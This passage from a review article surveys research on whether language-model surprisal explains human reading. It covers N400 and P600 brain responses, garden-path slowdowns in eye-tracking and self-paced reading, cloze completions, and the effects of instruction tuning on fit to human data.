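The first analysis was the usual comparison of regressions with and without surprisal. Surprisal significantly improved the regression in 17 of the 18 combinations of three models, three experiments and two responses.

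A regression can fit better overall and still make large errors, such as predicting a difference between two conditions that doesn't exist. Krieger and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate regression for each person, electrode and moment, with surprisal as the only predictor. They used these regressions to predict the voltage on every trial, then averaged the predictions by condition and compared them with the recordings.

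| Word and response | What people showed | 176 million parameters | 876 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Axe", N400 | Effects of expectedness and association | Right order, but weak effect of expectedness | Both effects | Both effects, but almost no effect of association after "sharpened" |
| "Axe", P600 | Effect of expectedness only | Almost no differences | Right effect, plus a small false one of association | Right effect, plus a small false one of association |
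| "Menu", N400 | No difference between entering and leaving | No difference | Very small false difference | Clear false difference |
| "Menu", P600 (corrected) | Larger in both implausible versions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "Tourist", N400 | No effect of plausibility | Slight false effect | False effect | False effect |
| "Tourist", P600 | Three steps | Two steps | Two steps | Two steps |

The models' predictions for the P600 to "tourist" distinguished "dismissed" from the two less plausible verbs, "weighed" and "signed", but did not distinguish those two from each other. Even where surprisal predicted the right pattern, the predicted differences were too small.

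The smallest model best predicted the N400 to "menu", probably because it gave the word almost the same probability whether John was entering or leaving the restaurant. Krieger and colleagues suspect that small models capture too little information about events and rely on associations between words. The largest model distinguished the two cases, as people do when they rate plausibility, so it predicted an N400 difference that people didn't show.

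The finding that larger models predict the N400 better does not necessarily conflict with this, because it concerns a different kind of sentence. In most N400 experiments, the more sensible word is also more closely related to the context, so a better model predicts more of the N400 differences correctly. In the menu sentences, a model whose scores better reflect the event's plausibility should predict the N400 worse.

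Krieger and colleagues conclude that the P600 is a better measure than the N400 of what they call "true surprisal", the surprisal of a word given everything a person knows about language and the world. They expect stronger models to match the P600 better, because such models should depend less on association. The largest model, LeoLM, did fit the P600 best in the axe and menu experiments, but the smallest model fitted it best in the tourist experiment. LeoLM was trained on over 30 times as much German text as the other two models, so its results can't show the effect of size alone.

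Other studies disagree about the P600. Frank and colleagues found no reliable link with surprisal, but Krieger and colleagues report that de Varda, Marelli and Amenta later found one when they analysed the same recordings with GPT models. The models in the first study were much weaker, which may explain the difference.

Whether association contaminates a model's surprisal depends on the sentence, though Krieger and colleagues treat it as contamination. A word related to the topic is often more likely to come next, and a good model should take that into account. Association is most clearly contamination when it changes a model's probabilities but not people's expectations. The "ate" versions of the axe sentences look like such a case, since cloze probability was 0.8% with either clause. But cloze can't distinguish between such unlikely words, so people's expectations may have differed too.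 After "sharpened", where cloze is more informative, the largest model gave almost the same surprisal with either clause, and people's responses in the cloze task also differed little.

### Association in ordinary text

Outside these constructed sentences, association may add little to predictability. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, using brain activity and self-paced reading times recorded together. This avoids a weakness of the axe and tourist experiments, in which the two kinds of data came from different people. The data came from 56 people who each read seven Dutch texts of about 600 words.

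Researchers can measure association in many ways, so Østergaard and colleagues tried ten measures. Some averaged the vectors of individual words in the context, and others used a model trained to represent whole sentences as vectors. The measures also varied in how much of the preceding text counted as context. For each measure, they fitted one regression to the N400 and another to reading times, and both regressions included the word's log-probability from GPT models.

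Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis accounts for the data than another, favoured no effect of association in 18 of the 20 regressions. In the other two, one for the N400 and one for reading times, they favoured an effect by less than three to one, which is weak evidence.

Both of these regressions used sentence vectors, but their effects conflicted. Related words produced a smaller N400, as in earlier experiments, but people read them more slowly. In the axe experiment, people had read related words faster. With so little evidence for either effect, the disagreement may be due to chance.

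The study doesn't rule out the association effects in the menu and axe sentences. Ordinary text contains almost no senseless words that are strongly related to their context, so log-probability may already capture most of what association contributes. Timing may also matter. Østergaard and colleagues cite two studies in which association stopped affecting the N400 when a delay separated the related context from the critical word. Texts of 600 words contain many such delays.

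Østergaard and colleagues did not analyse the P600, but they cite a 2025 conference study by Salicchi and Hsu that did. Once surprisal was in the regression, association helped to predict the P600 but not the N400. The retrieval-integration account predicts the opposite, so whether association affects the P600 in ordinary reading remains unsettled.

### Splitting surprisal in two

Li and Futrell propose that surprisal measures the total effort of processing a word, but that the N400 and the P600 each reflect only part of that effort. In their account, a reader first settles on a shallow interpretation that may not match the word on the page, then corrects it. In "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", a reader may at first take "antidote" for "anecdote".

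Their formula gives the probability that a reader who sees the word x in the context c will take it for the word w:

p(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) · e^(−λ·d(w, x))

Here p₀ is the reader's expectation before seeing the word, which Li and Futrell estimate with GPT-2. The distance d grows as w differs more from x in spelling and meaning. The number λ determines how closely the reader attends to the actual word. When λ is zero, the reader relies only on the expectation, and when it is very high, the reader always perceives the actual word.

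The shallow part of surprisal is the relative entropy between this interpretation and the original expectation, the same measure that Levy used for the size of an update. The remainder is whatever is left of the word's surprisal:

shallow part = D(shallow interpretation ‖ expectation) → N400

remainder = surprisal − shallow part → P600

In an invented example, "anecdote" has a probability of 0.5 and "antidote" has a probability of 0.001, or about 10 bits of surprisal. When the reader sees "antidote", the distance term divides the weight of "anecdote" by 50, to 0.01, and leaves the weight of "antidote" at 0.001. All other words are too different to matter. The reader therefore favours "anecdote" by ten to one, so the shallow part of the surprisal is 1.4 bits and the remainder is 8.6 bits. The theory predicts a small N400 and a large P600.

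Now suppose the word is "hearse", which also has a probability of 0.001 but resembles no expected word. The shallow interpretation has to be "hearse" itself, so all 10 bits of surprisal count toward the N400. Ordinary surprisal is the same for both words, so it can't explain why the brain responds to them differently.

Li and Futrell simulated six published experiments and analysed individual trials from three of them. The table shows t-values, which are statistically significant above about 2 or below about -2. The expected values are negative for the N400 and positive for the P600.

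| Experiment | Shallow part and N400 | Full surprisal and N400 | Remainder and P600 | Full surprisal and P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles and substituted words | −2.17 | −2.10 | 2.14 | 1.54 |
| Words swapped between clauses and substituted words | −2.60 | −1.80 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| "Amusing anecdote" sentences | −7.32 | −6.71 | 2.79 | −0.54 |

Splitting surprisal helped most in predicting the P600, which full surprisal did not predict in any of the three experiments. The shallow part usually predicted the N400 only slightly better than full surprisal did. When the roles were reversed so that the customer served the waitress, the simulation correctly produced a larger P600, but it also produced an N400 difference that people didn't show.

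Li and Futrell also had some freedom to fit their method to the results, because they chose a separate value of λ for each experiment, from 0.6 to 2, based on which gave the most suitable pattern. They also asked GPT-3 to suggest shallow interpretations, and their instructions included an example correcting "The hearty meal was devouring", one of the sentences they then simulated, to "The hearty meal was devoured". Other ways of generating the interpretations gave similar results, so this example is unlikely to explain the method's overall success.

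Li and Futrell also found that trials with a larger N400 tended to have a smaller P600, as the theory predicts for words with the same surprisal. However, a negative voltage that continues from the N400 window into the P600 window would produce the same pattern, regardless of how the reader processed the word.

If the theory is right, reading times should reflect both parts together, so they can rise even when the N400 stays the same. This happened in the tourist experiment, but the theory does not easily explain why. It predicts a larger P600 with an unchanged N400 only if readers first take "signed the tourist" for something more sensible, and the story contains no obvious alternative. Li and Futrell did not simulate this experiment, but their theory, like multi-stream models, implies that the lack of an alternative should have led to a larger N400.

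## Can word probability explain why readers go back and reread?

Readers also have trouble with sentences that make sense but have a misleading structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people assume that the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "remained". The sentence means that somebody fed the lamb to the girl, and she remained relatively calm. The control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", means the same but prevents the mistake. People read "remained" and the next few words more slowly in the first sentence than in the control, and psycholinguists call this difference a garden-path effect.

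Surprisal theory explains the effect with only one process and attributes the difficulty of "remained" to the improbability of the only structure it fits. In two-stage theories, readers commit to one structure, or to a few, and have to build a new one when those fail. This rebuilding, called reanalysis, takes time that the word's probability doesn't measure.

### Too little slowing

Both theories predict that people slow down at "remained", so the test is how much they slow down. The usual method comes from *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021). Participants in self-paced reading experiments read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary ones. The researchers fitted a regression to the ordinary sentences alone to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, then used it to predict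 reading times for the garden-path sentences. Under surprisal theory, each bit adds the same amount of time everywhere, so the predictions should match the measured times.

The predicted slowdowns were far smaller than the human ones. Each bit of surprisal added only about 2 milliseconds in total, spread over the following words, while the human effects averaged 15 to 28 milliseconds depending on the type of sentence. The surprisals came from an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, whose long sentences might have made difficult structures look too normal, but an LSTM trained on soap-opera dialogue did no better.

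Van Schijndel and Linzen also calculated how much extra surprisal would explain a 70-millisecond effect from an earlier experiment. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the rate that Smith and Levy reported, the critical word would need 17.5 extra bits, which means it would have to be about 185,000 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. The table shows how much longer participants spent on the word after "remained", averaged over 24 sentences of each type.

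| Ambiguous sentence | What the control adds | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" | A comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

Surprisal from GPT-2 and from an LSTM again predicted much smaller effects, and it didn't rank the three types correctly. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* gives a rough calculation for the "fed" sentences. GPT-2's surprisal for "remained" and the next two words was about 4 bits higher than in the control. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but people took over 300 milliseconds longer.

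Model predictions also fall short of Maze times. In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, the researchers had to multiply the predictions for sentences that violate grammatical expectations by 4 for GPT-2 and by 23 for a small recurrent network to match people's times on 90% of tests. They still thought a better model might close the gap.

People might give grammar more weight in their predictions than language models do. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, estimated how predictable each word was grammatically and gave that estimate its own weight in the regression. The predicted effects grew but were still far smaller than those in human readers.

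Key presses can't show how readers spend the time that word probability leaves unexplained. An average delay of 200 milliseconds could mean that every reader pauses for 200 milliseconds, or that one in five pauses for a full second and the rest don't pause.

### Moving on and looking back

Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading the same sentences. Each person read 52 experimental sentences and 40 ordinary ones from news articles, magazines and fiction. The researchers again fitted regressions to the ordinary sentences, controlling for word length, frequency and position, and applied them to the difficult ones.

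Their 409 sets of surprisal estimates came from models including transformers, recurrent networks, and networks that build an explicit grammatical structure as they predict each word. Other models randomly discarded earlier words to imitate the human memory limits that Oh and Linzen blame for other mismatches.

The table averages over the three types of garden-path sentence. For forward reading, it shows the prediction from GPT-2, which came closest to the human result. For the other measures, it shows the largest prediction from any of the models analysed in full (one per model family).

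| Measure | Word | Human effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time when the eyes then moved forward | Critical word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| First-pass time when the eyes then moved forward | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of backward eye movements | Critical word | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Rate of backward eye movements | Next word | 102% higher | 21% higher |
| Go-past time when the eyes moved back | Critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
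| Go-past time when the eyes moved back | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The percentages are relative to the control sentences. If readers looked back from the critical word 10 times in 100 in the control sentences, they would look back about 19 times in 100 in the ambiguous ones, and the model would predict about 11.

Surprisal predicted most or all of the slowing when readers moved straight on, but almost none of the extra time when they went back. If a reader was about to go back, even the first look at a word was about 51 milliseconds longer in ambiguous sentences, while surprisal predicted a difference of 6 milliseconds. Three of the model families predicted shorter go-past times on the next word in ambiguous sentences.

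The match for forward reading is less exact than it looks, because the human effect of 17 milliseconds has a 95% interval from 6 to 27. A prediction twice as large as GPT-2's would also have fit. In the "fed" sentences, GPT-2 clearly underestimated the slowdown in forward reading of the next word, predicting 11 milliseconds when readers slowed by 33.

Sorting trials by whether readers went back also affects how to interpret the match. Some readers who moved on may never have noticed the problem. In the self-paced experiment, people answered only 44% of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly for the "fed" sentences, so misunderstanding was common. Surprisal may therefore predict the extra time people take to read past "remained" without predicting the extra time they need to understand the sentence.

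Word probability also predicts forward reading better than rereading in sentences that aren't garden paths. Timkey and colleagues compared "The bus driver who the kids followed" with the easier "The bus driver who followed the kids". Forward reading at "the" was 17 milliseconds slower in the harder version, close to the 14 that GPT-2 predicted. Backward movements from "kids" rose by 154%, but the largest predicted increase was 24%.

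Better language models would probably not help. Models that were larger or trained for longer predicted smaller garden-path effects, and neither the grammatical structures nor the artificial forgetting made much difference. Timkey and colleagues suggest that surprisal reflects the effort of recognising a word, and perhaps of fitting it into the sentence when this goes smoothly, while the large delays occur when the word can't be fitted in smoothly. They cite an experiment that recorded eye movements and brain activity together, in which senseless final words always produced an N400, and also a large P600 when the reader looked back.

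### Could a steeper curve close the gap?

These predictions assume that each extra bit costs the same, so Timkey and colleagues calculated how much surprisal a linear link would need. They took the steepest plausible slope for go-past time, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the highest surprisal that the model with this slope gave to any word in the experimental sentences, 25 bits. They then assumed that the critical word was perfectly predictable in the control sentence, with a surprisal of zero:

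largest possible effect = 25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

They used 419 milliseconds as the lower bound for the human effect on the next word. The effect in their main results was 441 milliseconds, which makes the gap wider. For word probability to explain an effect of 419 milliseconds, the critical word would have to be about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence, a difference of about 34 bits.

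A curve that rises more steeply at high surprisal could produce larger effects from the same surprisal values. To test this without choosing a curve, the researchers sorted the garden-path sentences into four groups by GPT-2's surprisal for the critical word. They then compared each group with words from the ordinary sentences that had surprisal in the same range and appeared at about the same position.

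If difficulty depends only on surprisal, words matched on surprisal should be equally hard, whatever the shape of the curve. For words with surprisals between 12 and 15 bits, go-past time on the following word, where the delay is clearest, averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in ambiguous garden-path sentences. No single curve can fit both averages, and one that fits the ordinary sentences will predict too short a time for the garden-path sentences. Differences in word length and frequency didn't account for the result, and surprisals from the other model families gave similar results.

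This rules out every link in which difficulty rises with these models' surprisal. It doesn't rule out that people's own probabilities are different.

### Do models keep too many interpretations open?

People's probabilities could differ from a language model's because people consider fewer interpretations at once. A model may keep some probability on the interpretation in which somebody feeds the girl, and so give "remained" a higher probability. A reader who has dropped that interpretation has no way to fit "remained" into the sentence. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, published in May 2026, tests this idea.

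The probability of the next word is an average over interpretations, weighted by how likely each one is:

p("remained") = Σ p(interpretation) × p("remained" | interpretation)

In an invented example, the interpretation in which the girl feeds the lamb has a probability of 0.99 and gives "remained" a probability of 0.0001. The correct interpretation has a probability of 0.01 but gives "remained" a probability of 0.05. The weighted average probability of "remained" is about 0.0006, a surprisal of 10.7 bits. If a reader keeps only the wrong interpretation, the surprisal is 13.3 bits. Dropping the correct one adds 2.6 bits, or about 5 milliseconds of reading time at 2 milliseconds per bit.

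Ordinary language models have no setting for how many interpretations they keep, so the researchers used 20 networks that build grammatical structures. They made them keep between 1 and 1,000 structures after each word and compared the predictions with Huang and colleagues' self-paced reading times.

Keeping fewer structures generally increased the predicted garden-path effects, which were largest with 2 to 10 structures. But they were smallest with only one, because that structure was often wrong in the control sentences too. At every setting, the predicted effects were much smaller than the human effects.

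The researchers then removed every correct structure by hand, leaving only those in which the girl feeds the lamb. The predictions were still far too small, because the networks didn't give "remained" a low enough probability even when it was ungrammatical under every remaining structure. A different way of choosing which structures to keep can't solve that problem.

The results for ordinary sentences also count against the idea. The networks predicted reading times for these sentences better when they kept more structures. If human memory had a fixed limit, the same small number of structures should have worked best for both kinds of sentence.

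### What remains for surprisal theory

One response is to keep the idea that difficulty comes from changing beliefs but to leave the words out of the calculation. A word's surprisal divides into two parts:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + surprisal of the word given the new beliefs

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so "cat" and "table" should change a reader's beliefs about the structure by similar amounts. Their surprisals differ mostly because of the part of surprisal that doesn't reflect this change. If garden-path effects come from changes in beliefs about structure alone, ordinary surprisal mixes those changes with something irrelevant.

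Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, trained a network to give probabilities to whole sentence structures while the later words were still hidden. They measured how far each new word shifted those probabilities, using a family of measures that includes the relative entropy in Levy's proof:

D(new ‖ old) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ new(T) · [new(T) / old(T)]^(α − 1), summed over structures T

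As α approaches 1, this becomes relative entropy. Higher values of α give more weight to the most likely structures, and they brought the predictions closer to the human effects.

This was the only measure they tested that ranked the three types of garden path as people do, with "found" easiest and "fed" hardest. It still underpredicted the size of the effects, and it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a type were harder. The results support a role for structural beliefs, but they don't support the claim that a word's probability determines its difficulty.

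A more direct defence is that ordinary language models have the wrong probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) looked for a model with the right ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisals predicted people's self-paced reading times. A penalty kept the number of milliseconds per bit close to its original value. Without it, GPT-2 could have lowered its surprisal for the easy words and raised the number of milliseconds per bit.

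They then tested the smallest GPT-2 on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in this training. The table shows how much of the human slowing the model predicted on the word after "remained".

| Type of sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb…" | 7% | 73% |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb…" | 15% | 73% |
| "The girl found the lamb…" | 19% | 83% |

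GPT-2 evidently learned something general, since training on the "fed" sentences alone raised its prediction for the "found" sentences from 10 to 52 milliseconds. Training on all three types also improved its reading-time predictions for three collections of ordinary text, but made it worse at predicting the words themselves (its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80).

So some word probabilities can explain most of the garden-path effect in self-paced reading. Surprisal theory is persuasive partly because its probabilities come from experience of language, but these particular probabilities came partly from the reading times that the theory is supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves. If researchers may train a model however they like, they might always find one that fits, and no result could refute the theory.

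The method has limits. The same training on sentences like the one about the bus driver reproduced at most 22% of the human effect at the verb. Yoshida and colleagues suggest making the theory testable by restricting how models may learn their probabilities, for instance by training them on only as much text as a person could experience. Alternatively, the theory could require that readers' brains actually represent the competing structures, and researchers could then look for those representations.

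Eye movements already make this defence harder. The largest predicted slowdown in go-past time at the critical word was 29 milliseconds, while people slowed by 313, so GPT-2's difference in surprisal would have to be at least about eleven times as large to match them. If it were, and each bit still added the same reading time, the predicted slowdown in forward reading would rise from 12 milliseconds to about 130 or more, but readers slowed by only 17.

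A defender could reply that surprisal varies between readers. A reader who has dropped the correct structure finds "remained" much more surprising than one who still has it in mind, and perhaps only the first looks back. The networks restricted to the wrong structure count against this, since their surprisal was still too low. GPT-2 might do better after the extra training, but Yoshida and colleagues tested it only on self-paced reading, where readers cannot look back.

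## What does a mismatch reveal about the model?

When people reach "remained" in a garden-path sentence, they can slow down by 300 milliseconds, but GPT-2's surprisal predicts a slowdown of only 8. This gap could have several causes, each of which needs a different test: GPT-2 may have the wrong expectations, the assumed conversion from surprisal to reading time may be wrong, readers may be doing something besides predicting, or the analysis may contain an error.

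| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's expectations differ from people's | Swap the model | A model with other probabilities fits | After extra training by Yoshida and colleagues, GPT-2 predicted most of the garden-path slowing in self-paced reading |
| The linking hypothesis is wrong | Match words on surprisal | Matched words are equally hard, but difficulty follows a different curve | Garden-path words failed this test, since they took over twice as long as ordinary words with the same surprisal |
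| The measure reflects a process other than prediction | Swap the measure | The same surprisals fit one measure but not another | GPT-2 predicted forward reading well but almost none of the rereading |
| The analysis misleads | Repeat it without the suspected fault | The mismatch disappears | Inverse scaling survived when Oh and colleagues kept the test passages out of the training text |

Swapping the model is most informative when nobody used the human data to build the replacement. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) did use such data, adjusting models so that a regression on their surprisal would predict reading times as closely as possible. The fit improved, but the models became worse at predicting new text and at other language tasks. Because the researchers changed the models themselves, this is stronger evidence of a trade-off than a correlation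 across ready-made models. It still doesn't show that readers share the adjusted models' expectations, because if people slow down at certain words for reasons unrelated to prediction, the training will raise the surprisal of those words too.

Examining a model's internal layers can show whether it already computes a more human-like prediction than the one it outputs. When Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal from internal layers, most of the large models' disadvantage in predicting reading times disappeared, so that mismatch came partly from the choice of layer. Hidden states also distinguished possible events from impossible ones better than output probabilities did.

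A researcher can also test the linking hypothesis by keeping the model and changing the formula. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, replaced surprisal with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word before that word appears. The version that worked best was Rényi entropy:

H = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ p(w)^α, summed over the words w in the vocabulary

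Rényi entropy with α set to 0.5 gives unlikely words more weight than ordinary entropy does. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among 100 others. Ordinary entropy, which is the average surprisal, is 0.15 bits, while Rényi entropy is 2 bits. Rényi entropy predicted reading times better than surprisal in all 22 models that allowed the calculation, both for first-pass times in the Dundee Corpus and for self-paced reading in Natural Stories. This suggests that reading speed depends partly on how many continuations were possible, regardless of which word appeared. But models that predicted text better still fitted reading times worse under every formula, so these changes to how model probabilities are linked to reading times don't explain inverse scaling.

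Faults in the analysis can go unnoticed for years. In May 2025 the maintainers of Natural Stories announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were one word out of position. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, who report that over 120 papers cite the corpus, ask why surprisal seemed to predict reading times so well when the times were matched to the wrong words. Spillover may be part of the reason, because regressions that include the surprisal of neighbouring words can absorb some of a one-word shift. The error can't have created inverse scaling, which also appears in eye-tracking data from other texts. It matters more for comparisons between self-paced reading and Maze times on these stories, if researchers used the original release.

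Results can also depend on a few collections of text. Riccio and Maturo pooled eight collections and found that readers slowed down where predictions settled late. When they left out OneStop and Natural Stories, the average gain in the other six was not significant. Their estimate for a new collection ranges from a loss to a gain of about the same size.

### What does a good fit show?

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used the logit lens to trace word probabilities through the layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. The three models matched people's sentence completions about equally well, but the probabilities of the words people had supplied rose gradually in Pythia and changed sharply just before the output in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

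The researchers also counted how many of the ten most probable tokens at each layer were real words, using 2,398 sentence beginnings from the Provo Corpus. One beginning, about Easter Island's ecosystem, ends with "was suffering from the effects of". Pythia's top tokens for it were strings of brackets and other symbols at the second layer, but included "climate" and "disease" by the last. GPT-2's first layer already produced common words such as "the" and "a". RoBERTa generally produced real words in its early layers, word fragments and punctuation in its middle layers, and words again at the end.

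Some of this contrast may come from the logit lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to turn the final hidden state into probabilities, while Pythia uses two. The lens applies the output matrix to every layer, so Pythia's early predictions may look strange only because that matrix doesn't suit its early layers. But RoBERTa's route differs by design, because it is trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides.

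Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that the theory is deliberately neutral about mechanism. Futrell, Gibson and Levy, whom Buxó-Lugo and colleagues quote, count this as an advantage. They apply Levy's earlier argument about updating beliefs to meanings as well as grammatical structures. A theory that is neutral about mechanism belongs to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of explanation, which covers what a system works out and why, but not how. For example, a calculator and a person with a pencil can add the same numbers by different methods.

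Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that researchers who test dozens of models and keep the best-fitting one have chosen a mechanism, usually without giving a reason for it. They make the same objection to Oh and Linzen's proposal to weaken models' superhuman memory, because weakening it changes how the models compute probabilities.

The neutral reading is a good defence of the claim that improbable words are harder to process, but it means we can't infer a human-like mechanism from a good fit. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), transformers with a more human-like memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse, so ranking models by fit is not the same as ranking them by how closely they resemble people.

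### Do models expect the words people supply?

People's own guesses are a more direct check on a model's predictions. Jacobs and Grobol compared Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with people's answers for 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and two word fragments, probably the starts of "hive" and "wasp".

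Jacobs and Grobol found that the models ranked people's answers reasonably well but gave them too little probability. When about 75% of people supplied the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only about 25%. Its estimates were close for words supplied by nearly everyone or by about 1% of people, but too low in between. Jacobs and Grobol scored only the first token of each answer, which if anything overstates the model's probability for the whole word, because the probability of the verb "was" also counts toward "wasp".

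Part of the missing probability goes to words that nobody supplied. To allow for this, they rescaled the model's probabilities so that those of the supplied words added up to 1:

rescaled p(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), summed over all the words v that people supplied

The model still underestimated most answers, though it may have slightly overestimated the most popular ones.

This seems to contradict Oh and Linzen, who suspect that people's predictions are more spread out than models'. But the cloze task may make people look more certain than they are. If everyone considers "hive" 60% likely and "swarm" 40% likely, and everyone writes down the more likely word, "hive" will get 100% of the responses. Jacobs and Grobol also suggest that people may not choose words strictly in proportion to how strongly they come to mind. So even comparing two sets of probabilities requires a linking hypothesis.

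The predictions of the models that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tested matched human responses least well for unlikely words, but cloze data are too sparse to show whether the models were wrong. According to *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), even the largest sets of completions have only 40 to 100 answers per sentence. With 100 answers, a word with a true probability of 0.5% can be measured only as 0%, 1% or a higher whole percentage, so even a model that predicted the true probability exactly would not match the data.

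Larger Pythia models generally matched people's completions better and relied less on common phrases. The rank correlation between model probabilities and scores from a 5-gram model fell from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 in the largest. The match in meaning improved only slightly. Jacobs and Grobol listed the 20 nearest neighbours of each word among the models' completions and among people's, and the overlap rose from 48.7% to 49.8% between the same two models.

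In English, larger models match people's sentence completions better but reading times worse. So the worse match to reading times can't simply be due to large models having less human-like expectations. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that completing a sentence depends more on meaning and distant context than reading does.

### Does instruction tuning make a model more human-like?

Most of this evidence comes from small or mid-sized base models with public weights. The largest model Jacobs and Grobol used had 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest of the 21 models whose layers Kuribayashi and colleagues examined had 66 billion. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, from September 2026, still relied on GPT-2, with GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT as a check. All four model families date from 2022 or earlier. Commercial chatbots are usually larger, and their developers train them further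 to follow instructions and to reason.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested whether instruction tuning improves the fit to reading times. The table shows the gain from adding surprisal for four of the pairs they compared. Higher values mean a better fit.

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
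| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |

Across all seven tuned models and both datasets, tuning improved the fit of surprisal in 8 of 14 comparisons. But tuning usually made the models worse at predicting text, and among base models, worse prediction goes with a better fit to reading times, so some improvement would be expected from that alone. When surprisal and entropy measures were both included, the tuned models did worse than base models of the same perplexity in 32 of 34 comparisons. None of the tuned models came close to the smallest GPT-2, which scored above 15 on both datasets.

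The researchers suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Falcon's developers had not used. But a GPT-3.5 version trained without it also did worse than GPT-3. Prompting the tuned models for simple sentences improved their results, but they still did worse than small base models.

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested 25 models from the T5 and LLaMA families in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*. They measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds and so can't isolate the N400. Instruction tuning improved the match to brain activity by 6.2% on average, but it generally didn't improve the match to reading times. Some of the improvement came simply from training on more text, since a LLaMA model also improved when Aw and colleagues removed the instructions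 from its tuning data.

The two results are compatible because Aw and colleagues predicted brain activity from the models' hidden states but reading times from word probabilities. The match between hidden states and brain activity also rose steeply with model size (correlation 0.95). *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite trend for surprisal. A tuned or larger model may therefore represent more of what the brain represents without predicting words as people do.

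Later brain studies had mixed results. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Alpaca and Vicuna, two of the same kinds of tuned LLaMA model, predicted fMRI activity during natural reading no better than base models did. In another 2025 study, which used models that process images as well as text, prompted models predicted brain activity during film watching better than base models did.

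*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of base and tuned models. The researchers collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, including one in which people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. They then measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave to each person's actual response. Tuned models predicted the responses less well than their base versions in almost every comparison, and the gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

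The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people's responses. Tuned models tend to put more probability on their top answer, but this can't fully explain the gap, because that answer also matched people's answers less often. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's responses better, even in experiments left out of its training.

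These data record people's choices, not their reading times. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), the closest recent evidence on surprisal, compared surprisal with judgments of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning improved the match for Llama models on metaphors from ordinary text, but otherwise made it worse. None of these studies measured the N400, so they don't show whether instruction tuning would improve or worsen the match with N400 responses.

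### Can researchers still get the probabilities?

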